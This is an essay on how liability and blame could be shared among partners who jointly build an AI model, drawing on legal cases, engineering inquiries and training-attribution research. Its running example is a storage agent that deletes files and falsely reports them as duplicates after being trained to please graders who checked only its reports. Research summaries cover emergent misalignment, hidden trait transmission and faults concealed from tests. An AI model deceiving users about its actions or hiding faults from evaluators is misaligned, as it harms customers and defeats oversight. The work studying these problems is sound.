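Each partner's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most partners think the model passed the tests, most think the safeguards are adequate, and most oppose release. If the partners vote on the two conditions and then apply their rule, they release the model, although B and C both think they shouldn't. If they vote directly on release, they reject it, but they cannot give a reason that most of them accept.

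Changing how the votes on each question are counted does not solve this. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept any consistent opinions the members may hold, give every member equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent group views. To stay consistent, a group usually stops settling each question separately, so its view on release can differ from that of most members. The group still consists only of its members and their rules, but nobody can work out its views by polling the members on one question at a time. List and Pettit consider this a good reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

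A direct vote on release is also more cautious than separate votes on whether the model has passed its tests and whether its safeguards are adequate. Any release that wins a direct vote would win both separate votes, because a majority must then believe that both conditions are met, but a release can win both separate votes and still lose a direct vote. Suppose each of three partners judges each condition correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the model meets both conditions, separate votes release it in about 80 percent of cases and a direct vote in about 70 percent. If it has passed its tests but its safeguards are inadequate, separate votes wrongly release it in about 9 percent of cases and a direct vote in about 7 percent. Giving every partner a veto would reduce wrongful releases to 0.4 percent, but it would also block a safe model about three times in four.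 Real partners read the same test reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so wrongful releases would probably be more common than these figures suggest.

Suppose the partners vote on the conditions and release the model, and its inadequate safeguards lead to harm. B can say it warned about the safeguards. C misjudged them but opposed release. A wanted to release the model but could not have done so alone. A and C may each deserve blame for a careless judgement, but the release followed from a rule that all three had adopted. List and Pettit would hold the consortium responsible for the release, and the partners responsible for their votes and for how they designed the procedure. B therefore bears some responsibility too, because it agreed to a rule that allowed release against the wishes of most partners.

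A partner can also vote dishonestly. If B expects to lose the vote on the safeguards, it can vote that the model failed its tests even though it believes the model passed. The consortium then finds by two votes to one that the model failed, and does not release it. B has prevented the harm, but the minutes now contain a false judgement that may mislead whoever next works on the model. Written reasons for each vote would make this harder.

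### Whether a group can deserve blame

List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. A consortium with a release committee, access to all the test results and the power to withhold the weights could meet all three.

Supporters of this view think that blaming only individuals can leave nobody to answer for serious harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company still failed, because English law then required proof that one of its most senior people was personally guilty. Parliament changed this in 2007 by creating an offence that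 depends on how an organisation manages its activities.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that an agent is morally responsible only for what it brings about through its own intentions and its own body, and a company has neither. On this view, when a consortium releases a model, the only agents are the people who vote for the release and the person who uploads the file. Velasquez also warns that blaming the company helps guilty individuals hide and shifts the punishment to employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

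List and Pettit reply that a group and an individual can both control the same act. They compare this to water boiling in a closed flask until the glass breaks. One particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the partners' rule made release almost certain, whichever employee uploaded the weights. Holding the consortium responsible does not excuse an employee who knew of the danger.

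This is a good answer to the claim that only people act, but it does not address the complaint that innocent people bear the punishment. That complaint has less force against a consortium than against a large public company, because a fine would fall mainly on the few partners that wrote the rules. It still has some force for employees who might lose their jobs.

### When a joint company's owners have to pay

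Suppose the four makers each put $1 million into their joint company, and its customers win $10 million in damages. Because of limited liability, each maker would lose at most its $1 million, even if the company could not pay the full damages. Without this protection, a university could hardly afford to become an owner.

Claimants can hold the owners liable in two ways. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes both, as the US Supreme Court set them out for toxic-waste cases. A court may disregard the company's separate existence ("pierce the corporate veil"), usually because the owners abused it, for instance to commit fraud. Or it may hold an owner liable for its own conduct if that owner ran the polluting site itself.

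The case behind this distinction concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. Between 1965 and 1972 the plant belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods. The federal government sued over the cost of cleaning up the plant's waste. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, Souter (1998) held for the court that a parent company is not liable as an operator just because it took part in and controlled its subsidiary's operations. It becomes an operator only if it manages the plant itself. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, managing the plant means directing operations "specifically related to the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste", or decisions about environmental compliance.

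The trial judge had relied on little more than CPC's ownership of the subsidiary and control of its board. The Supreme Court thought this was not enough, because people who hold posts in both companies normally act for the subsidiary when they do its business. But one CPC manager who held no post at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, and the court sent the case back for a closer look at his role.

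By the same reasoning, the telephone company would not be liable for the joint company's agent merely because two directors it had appointed voted for release. It might be liable if its own safety manager, who had no post at the joint company, decided which of the agent's safeguards to switch off. Bestfoods interprets a statute on waste, so a court would not have to apply it to software.

### The Samarco dam

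A much larger case concerns Samarco, an iron ore company owned equally by the Brazilian miner Vale and the Anglo-Australian miner BHP. BHP held its half through a Brazilian holding company that had no employees in 2012. On 5 November 2015 Samarco's Fundão Dam in south-east Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied mining waste. The collapse killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and polluted the River Doce for over 600 kilometres, down to the Atlantic.

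More than 600,000 people, businesses, municipalities and other bodies sued BHP in England, where one of its two parent companies was based at the time. In November 2025, the High Court judge Finola O'Farrell ruled in *Município de Mariana v BHP* that BHP was liable under Brazilian law.

Samarco had the features that make a joint company attractive. It had its own managers, records and revenue, and the owners' agreement described its executive board as independent. But BHP and Vale each appointed two of the four voting directors, and those directors chose the chief executive. The owners could agree on decisions before a board meeting and instruct the directors to carry them out. If the owners disagreed, a proposal normally failed, but a deadlock counted as approval for expansion projects that met certain conditions, including funding. This exception could commit Samarco to growth that one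 of its two owners opposed, though O'Farrell's conclusions on control do not rest on it.

#### How the judge decided who was in control

Brazil's environmental law makes a polluter liable without fault, and defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the harmful activity. Courts consider who controlled the activity, who took part in it or created the risk, who financed it and who profited. If there are several polluters, each is liable for the full damage.

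Both sides accepted that a controlling shareholder is not liable just for having and using its votes. O'Farrell thought voting on matters such as strategy, dividends and executives' pay would probably not be enough either. But she found that BHP was involved in Samarco "at every level", down to detailed operations. BHP's staff sat on all of Samarco's committees. In 2011 BHP and Vale replaced the chief executive and gave his successor a list of "things we require" and another of "things we recommend". BHP audited Samarco's technical risks and made one of its managers the "risk owner" for a failure of the dam. It also reviewed, approved and helped fund projects that increased production and raised the dam.

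BHP's internal rules classed Samarco as an independent joint venture that BHP did not control, but O'Farrell looked at what happened in practice. She concluded that BHP and its equal co-owner controlled Samarco together, although BHP might have argued that nobody did, since neither owner could get its way without the other.

She also found BHP at fault, which would have made it liable even without the environmental law. She held that by August 2014 BHP knew or should have known that the dam drained badly, that weak, clay-like waste had spread into the part that held it up, and that cracks and seepage showed the slope had become unstable. BHP's own risk assessments had listed studies of whether the waste might liquefy, but Samarco kept raising the dam, and the studies were still outstanding when it collapsed.

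O'Farrell rejected the claimants' argument that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder under Brazilian company law, which matters for owners elsewhere. BHP was therefore liable for what it did at the dam rather than for being an owner. This resembles the direct route in Bestfoods, although the Brazilian test is wider because it also counts finance and profit.

The judgment has limited force as a precedent. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* points out that the judge applied Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. Under English law, a parent company can owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms, depending on how much control it actually exercises. Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark 36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* leaves open whether a case on similar facts would end the same way.

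The most awkward part of the reasoning for a consortium's members is that BHP's audits and its risk owner counted as evidence that it was responsible for the dam. This might discourage a partner in an AI company from looking too closely at the company's safety work. But BHP was at fault for leaving known dangers uncorrected. A partner that found an untested safeguard and had it fixed would be in a far better position, since it might prevent the harm altogether.

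#### Appeals and damages

In a second *Município de Mariana v BHP* judgment, in January 2026, O'Farrell ordered BHP to pay 90 percent of the claimants' recoverable costs of the first trial and refused it permission to appeal on liability. BHP then asked the Court of Appeal for permission, and its refusal in May normally ends the matter. Fraser (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, wrote that there was ample evidence for the finding that BHP was a polluter and that BHP did not "come close" to the threshold for challenging it.

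The claimants have not yet received any damages. They are seeking £36 billion, but BHP said after the 2025 judgment that settlements in Brazil would cut the claim by about half, according to Fosse 107's *High Court rules company liable for Brazil dam collapse*. The trial on damages was due to begin in October 2026. Fraser now expects it to run from the second part of 2027 into 2028, and says the two sides' costs had already passed £300 million.

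A dispute between law firms could cause further delay. A committee representing the claimants tried to replace Pogust Goodhead, the firm that brought the case, with Bailey Glasser International, but the High Court annulled the change. Parreiras (2026, *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*) reported on 17 November that the Court of Appeal would hear the committee's appeal, which affects 442,000 claimants. BHP complains that the dispute has disrupted preparations for the damages trial, according to Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*.

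The victims sued BHP in England but not its co-owner, Vale. BHP argued that Vale should share any liability, and in 2023 the court let BHP bring Vale into the case (Insurance Journal, 2023). The two companies settled in July 2024, agreeing that each would pay half of whatever the claimants recover. More than 70,000 people have brought a separate claim against Vale in the Netherlands, according to Macao News (2025).

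Victims in Brazil have had other sources of money. In 2016 Samarco and its owners set up the Renova Foundation, which had funded more than $6 billion of rehousing, repairs and compensation by 2023. In October 2024, days after the English trial began, the companies settled with the Brazilian authorities. ICTJ's *London Judge Finds Global Mining Company BHP Group Liable* (2025) gives Samarco's share as 132 billion reais, then about $23 billion, which it will pay over 20 years. So the joint company and its owners paid large sums without a judgment from London, but under pressure from prosecutors and governments that few victims of an AI model could count on.

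### A "CERN for AI" and immunity from courts

Governments could build a model through a treaty organisation instead of a company. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) discusses a joint project that would give safety researchers access to advanced models and large amounts of computing. In the same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has used the comparison more modestly, for shared computing centres for European researchers and companies.

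Treaty organisations are usually immune from national courts, which keeps any one member state from using its judges to control a body that belongs to all of them. CERN's 2004 protocol makes a few exceptions, including claims over accidents involving its vehicles. It also requires CERN to provide a way to settle other claims for damage. If an AI laboratory copied these terms, a pedestrian hit by one of its vans could go to court, but a customer whose files its model had deleted would have to use whatever procedure the laboratory offered.

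Such procedures can fail badly. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN is supposed to provide a way to settle private claims, but it refused to consider the victims', and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN apologised that year and proposed a $400 million programme, but member states contributed only a small part of the money.

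Victims can also ask the organisation to waive its immunity, ask their own government to take up their claim, or sue a company that deployed the model, since the company would have no immunity of its own. American courts may hear some claims over commercial activity, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that many international organisations have no more immunity than foreign governments. The Indian villagers who won that ruling later lost their case because the conduct they complained of had taken place mainly outside the United States.

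Suing the member states is unlikely to work. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. The House of Lords held in 1989 that creditors could not recover the council's debts from its member states, although the states later paid about £182 million to settle. The council was a legal person separate from its members, as a company is from its owners. Its creditors were mostly banks and metal traders, which could have demanded guarantees before dealing with it, whereas people harmed by an AI model would have had no such opportunity.

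The proposals concentrate on membership, money, security and access to computing. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a procedure for compensating people harmed by the laboratory's models. This gap matters most for a Multinational AGI Consortium, because its monopoly would leave no other developer to sue.

An EU joint undertaking, the form the EU uses for its shared supercomputers, would avoid much of the problem. It must compensate for damage its staff cause in the course of their duties. Victims can bring claims before the EU's Court of Justice, though the liability of the undertaking's members is limited. The founders of a wider treaty organisation could achieve something similar by waiving immunity for such claims and requiring the laboratory to hold insurance. They would need to agree on this before the laboratory trained its first model, since after a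 disaster each member state would have a financial reason to keep the immunity.

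## Can a failure be traced to one partner's work?

A single organisation that builds and owns a model can compensate victims without working out which of its teams made the mistake. But partners in a consortium can rarely avoid working out which of them made it, whether each pays only for its own stage or one compensates the customers and then claims the others' shares.

To trace the storage agent's failure to one partner's work, investigators have to compare the agent with a version with a different training history and ask how it would behave if a particular stage had not happened. They cannot tell from the agent's weights, because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that pretraining set.

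The obvious way to test whether one partner's stage of training caused a failure is to train the model again without that stage. This is affordable for small models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch at about $35,000. A frontier model costs thousands of times as much, and a consortium might need a new run for each partner whose work it wanted to test.

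### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a cheaper method. They define the effect of a stage as

> effect = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′)

where θ stands for the finished model's weights and θ′ for the weights it would have had if training had skipped every step in that stage. The function γ measures the model's behaviour on an input x. For the storage agent, x could be a list of deleted files, and γ the logarithm of the probability that the agent reports them as duplicates. A positive effect would mean that the stage made the false report more likely.

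Nobody has the weights θ′, so the method estimates the effect from records of the actual training:

1. For each training step in the stage, look up how far the step moved the weights and the momentum, a running total of recent adjustments that influences the next ones.
2. Follow this displacement through all the later steps. Each may enlarge, shrink or redirect it, depending on the training settings and on how sharply the model's error curves at that point.
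3. Multiply the displacement left at the end by the gradient of γ, which gives the rate at which the behaviour changes with each weight.
4. Add up the results for all the steps in the stage.

Following the displacements takes the most computing, but investigators need to do it only once. They can then calculate a score for any input, including one that reveals a problem years after training.

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining without a stage. For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the average correlation was about 0.95. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 that learned in three stages to detect toxic comments, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. It was lower for a network that detected blond hair in celebrity photographs, at 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third.

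The scores can also help locate a fault. The researchers divided one training run into ten stages to find where a model had learned to associate toxicity with words for race, gender or religion. The association weakened when they retrained without the three highest-scoring stages and grew stronger when they left out the two stages with negative scores.

These models were tiny by current standards. The largest language model in the overhead tests had 410 million parameters, and Mistral Large 4 is more than two thousand times as large. The researchers trained only about 788,000 parameters that they had added to the model. Keeping the necessary records made training the image models three to six times slower, but it added only 10 to 20 percent to the time for this light kind of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues consider use on large models an open problem.

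The method is also less reliable for some partners than for others. It uses a first-order approximation, which assumes that effects are proportional to the change in the weights, and this is true only for small changes. The researchers' upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps since the stage began, so estimates should be best for late, short stages such as the start-up's fine-tuning, and worst for the cloud company's pretraining. A court could end up with much better evidence about the start-up than about the cloud company simply because the start-up worked later.

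The university's contribution would be even harder to isolate, because the cloud company mixed the forum posts with other data throughout pretraining. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues scattered poisoned images through a training run. Their method picked out the poisoned batches fairly well when the images were concentrated in a few batches, but less clearly when every batch contained some.

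The question also leaves out what each partner's work should be compared with. If the cloud company had skipped pretraining, the start-up would have fine-tuned random weights, and the result could not have written any report. In that sense, pretraining caused everything the agent did. A court would be more interested in how the agent would have behaved if the cloud company had pretrained it carefully, and someone would have to define careful pretraining. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", because a stage may reflect choices that others made earlier.

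### Why the partners' shares may not add up

If the four makers could retrain the agent as often as they wanted, they could replace the university's posts, the start-up's tuning, or both with neutral substitutes and measure how often the agent files a false report in each case.

| | Neutral tuning | Start-up's tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral data** | 0% | 1% |
| **University's posts** | 1% | 20% |

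Removing the posts lowers the rate from 20 to 1 percent, and so does removing the start-up's tuning. Each removal lowers the rate by 19 points, which makes 38 in total, but there are only 20 points to explain. If investigators instead start with neutral data and tuning and add only one contribution, either one raises the rate by 1 point. The other 18 points appear only when both are present. More accurate measurement would not resolve this, because all four figures are already exact.

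Comparing saved checkpoints gives yet another answer. The rate was 1 percent before the start-up's tuning and 20 percent afterwards, so the start-up seems to have caused 19 points and the university 1 point. But this split arises only because the start-up worked second. Zhang and colleagues' method can't settle the question either. It adds up the effects of individual steps, so its scores for the two stages always sum to its score for both together, whereas the true effects here are 19 points for each stage and 20 for both.

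The Shapley method averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. The university adds one point if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its share is 10. The start-up's share is also 10, and the two shares add up to the full 20 points. The method always divides the whole amount, gives equal shares to parties with identical effects and gives nothing to a party that never makes a difference.

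These are reasonable principles of fairness, but no experiment could show that they are the right ones. The result also depends on whom investigators include. If they add the cloud company, the average over all six possible orders gives it 7 points and the other two 6.5 each. The cloud company did nothing wrong, but it gets the largest share because without its pretraining there would be no agent and no false reports. Partners could still avoid an argument by agreeing in their contract to use the Shapley method, but they would be choosing a rule for sharing costs.

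### Emergent misalignment and the model it starts from

The figures in this example are invented, but researchers have found real interactions between stages. The best-known involve emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions, most of them unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have a similar effect when the sample requests openly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

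The damage also depended on the starting model. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. In a consortium, one partner might supply the coding tasks and another the model, and neither could predict the result from its own contribution alone.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining directly by training small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two possible answers, which they labelled aligned and misaligned. They taught each model to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned ones for a single task and topic, and measured how far the change spread to other topics.

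On the hardest task, misaligned answers on other topics rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the proportion of misaligned examples in pretraining increased from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent regardless of the pretraining data. So the same fine-tuning could produce about twice as many misaligned answers depending on the pretraining, but only on some tasks. Because the labels were arbitrary and neither answer was harmful, this is good evidence that pretraining and fine-tuning interact, but a poor guide to how strongly they would interact in a real model.

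*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports similar evidence for models trained on ordinary language. A model's internal activity on particular alignment questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well it would score on those questions afterward. Some of what goes wrong in fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model the fine-tuner received.

### When the same data can help or harm

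Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems to the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. In some documents the AI behaved well, and in others it deceived people or sought power. The training was otherwise nearly the same, and all the models then had identical fine-tuning. The researchers tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

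| Documents added | When | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 35% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| AI behaving badly | Last tenth of pretraining | 67% | 45% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| AI behaving well | Brief extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% |

Documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first. But after fine-tuning, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option less often than the one that had not. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the model was still worse after fine-tuning.

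If the university had supplied these documents, nobody could say whether it had done harm without knowing when the cloud company used them and what the start-up did next. Although the researchers trained each version only once and used models far behind the frontier, their experiment undermines any rule that assigns a fixed amount of blame to a dataset.

The last row of the table shows that ordinary fine-tuning can undo earlier safety work. The rate rose from 1 to 15 percent, although the fine-tuning data contained about 150,000 safety examples. Tice and colleagues think this is because those examples mostly covered misuse and toxic language, whereas their tests covered deception and the pursuit of power. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them more willing to answer dangerous requests.

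In a consortium, the cloud company could say that the start-up destroyed a safeguard. The start-up could reply that it used standard data and that nobody had told it the safeguard existed or how easily it would break.

### Faults that later stages hide

Training data that looks harmless can pass misalignment from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as models trained on numbers from aligned versions.

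In related tests with preferences for particular animals, a trait generally passed between models only if both came from the same base model. A list of numbers could therefore be safe for one consortium but harmful for another that used the same base model as the list's generator, and a data partner could read every line without finding anything wrong.

Askin and colleagues separated the influence of a teacher model from that of the training data. They used the same misaligned teacher to train copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 on different sets of prompts. Students trained on general subjects gave misaligned answers 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for those trained on mathematics problems and 7 percent for a model without this training. The teacher determined which tasks and topics the misbehaviour affected most, while the data determined how much of it the student picked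 up. Controlled experiments can therefore show what kind of influence each partner had, even when that influence can't be divided into percentages.

A later partner can also hide an earlier one's mistake by trying to correct it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could then pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding tasks.

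Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. With 90 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code it was still 22 percent, so more than four times as much bad data added less than three points. The same increase in bad data raised GPT-4.1's rate from 31 to 43 percent. A court would therefore get a misleading answer if it divided the harm in proportion to the bad data each partner supplied, as the judge in the Arvin case did with land and time.

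This could also lead investigators to the wrong partner. Suppose the start-up had unknowingly hidden a fault in this way, and the telephone company then told the agent to write its reports in a template that resembled the faulty training data. The false reports would begin the day it did so. The template would be a cause of them, but the fault would be much older.

### What investigators can still establish

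Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, borrow a comparison between a salad and a blended soup. A cook can remove an ingredient from a salad but not from a soup, where a bad taste may come from the combination. They think an AI supply chain can resemble either, depending on the components and how closely someone can examine them.

The telephone company's part in the storage agent can mostly be separated from the rest. Investigators could copy the agent, remove the target for freed space and run the same tasks again within days. If the false reports stopped, the target was one of their causes. To test the start-up's part, they could return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning with graders who check the disks. This would cost more, but far less than new pretraining. Removing the influence of the university's posts would require new pretraining,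 so investigators might have to settle for an experiment on a smaller model and argue about whether its results apply to the larger one.

All these tests involve changing a cause and observing the new result. Working backwards from a false report to its cause is much less promising, because different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives this as one reason why people struggle to trace a failure along a supply chain to a single source.

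A forward test may be enough to establish liability. If careful grading would have prevented the false reports, the start-up's carelessness made a difference, whatever else contributed. But the test would not show whether the start-up should pay 30 percent of the damages or 90 percent. Several liability therefore works best when one partner's fault, such as hiding a backdoor in the weights, causes the harm whatever the others do. Where the stages interact, judges or the partners' contract must set the shares by some rule of fairness.

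### The records each partner would have to keep

None of these tests is possible if the partners have thrown away the materials. For the storage agent, they would need at least the following.

| Partner | Records | What investigators could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| University | Every version of the dataset, its sources and the filtering rules | Find the forum posts and train a small model without them |
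| Cloud company | Checkpoints, training settings and the order in which the model saw the data | Find out when a habit first appeared, or resume training from an earlier point |
| Start-up | The base model it received, the reward program, the graders' instructions and all test results, including failures | Repeat the fine-tuning with one thing changed |
| Telephone company | Instructions, permissions, software versions and logs of the agent's actions | Run the same tasks again without the target |

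If a model wrote any of the training data, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the partners should also record which model it was and which base model it came from, since reading the data may reveal nothing.

Keeping a complete record of pretraining would be impractical. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes, before counting the momentum and other settings that Zhang and colleagues' method requires. Partners would have to save checkpoints at intervals instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that investigators could reconstruct the missing steps from these, though this would add further approximation. Fine-tuning is shorter, so the start-up could keep a much fuller record.

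Developers vary widely in which training records they publish. The non-profit EleutherAI has published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia research models, along with the means to reconstruct the exact order of the training data, but the largest of these models has only 12 billion parameters. NVIDIA's published datasets and recipes for Nemotron would let an outsider repeat some of the training, but they don't record what happened in a particular run. The documentation duties in the EU's AI Act do not include keeping every checkpoint. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found many frontier developers opaque about their safety measures, testing and governance.

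They contrast this with aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. A consortium could copy the principle, but it couldn't trace a model's weights to written requirements the way aviation engineers trace lines of code.

Kierans and colleagues also describe an American case from 1932 over cargo lost from barges under tow. The court faulted the tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A court might likewise fault a start-up that deleted its only copy of the original base model to save a few hundred dollars, even if other start-ups did the same.

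Each partner would normally hold its own records, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could disclose only the results that favour it. The EU's presumptions against a defendant that withholds evidence may not help another partner, so the partners could agree to have an independent custodian store copies of the most important records and release them to all the partners after a serious incident. This would also preserve the start-up's records if the company went out of business.

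If a file is too large or too confidential to deposit, a partner could instead give the custodian a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, on the day it hands over its work. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents, but if the partner later produced an altered dataset or checkpoint, the altered file's fingerprint would not match the one the custodian holds.

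## Which partners can see a failure coming and stop it?

The records investigators use to trace a failure often contain warnings that someone could have read beforehand. If anyone at the start-up had compared the storage agent's reports with the disks during training, they would have noticed the false reports long before a customer lost a file. But a warning is useful only if the person who sees it understands it and can either stop the work or reach someone who can. In a consortium, the person who sees the warning and the person who can stop the work may belong to different organisations.

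AI consortia have few public inquiries to learn from, but scientists and engineers have built large machines from one another's parts for decades, and official investigations have examined some of their failures in detail. Those parts had written specifications, which a model's behaviour mostly lacks, so these cases probably understate how hard it is to notice a fault in a jointly built model.

### A navigation error that two teams could have found together

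NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared on 23 September 1999 while entering orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and monitored it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft.

The spacecraft turned itself with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so the navigators had to know how strong the push was. Lockheed Martin provided the propulsion data, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that ground software recorded the pushes in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor.

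Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators noticed that something was wrong. They could not tell how serious it was, because they could directly measure only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of each push was sideways. Different ways of calculating the course also disagreed, and one of them consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars. The navigators discussed these discrepancies informally and by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

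| When | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction | 226 km |
| Estimates during the final week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Calculation after the loss | 57 km |

The spacecraft could survive at altitudes down to about 80 kilometres. Shortly before arrival, the staff discussed an emergency correction to raise its course, but they had not prepared or tested one. The commands already on board left them no time to send a correction and check the result. A change of orbit could also have delayed the spacecraft's next task, relaying signals for a lander due in December.

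JPL had the authority to order the correction and its navigators had the evidence, but the navigators did not know the spacecraft well. They had joined shortly before launch and taken no part in the design reviews. Lockheed Martin's engineers knew the spacecraft but did not understand the navigators' concerns. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the error was found two days later. The two teams had probably known enough between them to find it as early as April.

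JPL took the blame in public. Its director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" (*Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*). Tom Gavin, a senior JPL manager, said that nobody was blaming Lockheed Martin and that JPL's own checks should have caught the mistake (*Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*). Defenders of a single lead organisation would want a coordinator to behave this way. Taking the blame was easier for JPL than it would be for a company, because no outsider was hurt and the American taxpayer bore the loss, usually put at about $125 million.

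### Test results that Perkin-Elmer explained away

The people who notice a discrepancy may also decide that it doesn't matter. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that it could not focus properly. Only about 15 percent of a star's light fell within a small central circle that should have received 70 percent. The contractor Perkin-Elmer had polished the edge of the main mirror about 0.002 millimetres too low.

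Perkin-Elmer had shaped the mirror using a null corrector, an optical device that serves as a template for the surface. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under Lew Allen, the director of JPL, traced the fault to this device. The company had since kept the device as it was during the work, and the board found that its lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Perkin-Elmer had matched the mirror almost perfectly to a faulty template. The start-up in the example made a similar mistake when it trained the agent to satisfy graders who looked only at its reports.

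Two other devices revealed the error at the time. One imitated a perfect mirror and helped technicians align the equipment. The other, made only of lenses, measured the curve of the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's optical staff thought both were less precise than the main device, so they attributed the discrepancies to these two devices. Even the less precise one was reliable to 0.14 of a wavelength of light, easily accurate enough to detect the mirror's error of about 0.4. Some of the staff remained deeply worried, but the board found no sign that they had formally raised their concerns outside their division.

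NASA had several chances to check Perkin-Elmer's mirror. It had accepted the company's plan to rely on a single testing device, even though astronomers knew that this type of telescope was prone to the same error. It had also had Kodak make a spare mirror by entirely different methods, and could have used Kodak's mirror or instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's. A full test of the assembled optics would have cost about as much as the optics, but a much cheaper test could have found an error this large. Advisers recommended simple checks late in the project, but the project's managers were preoccupied with costs, delays and the threat of cancellation.

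Quality staff could not do their job either. Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers, with the agreement of NASA's project office, kept quality inspectors from both organisations out of important areas. The optical division assembled the null corrector behind a door with a coded lock, and the inspectors did not know the device existed until the division moved it to the test chamber. Perkin-Elmer's inspectors also reported to the manager of the project they were inspecting. Allen's board recommended giving quality staff free access, a separate reporting line to top management and "clear authority to stop work".

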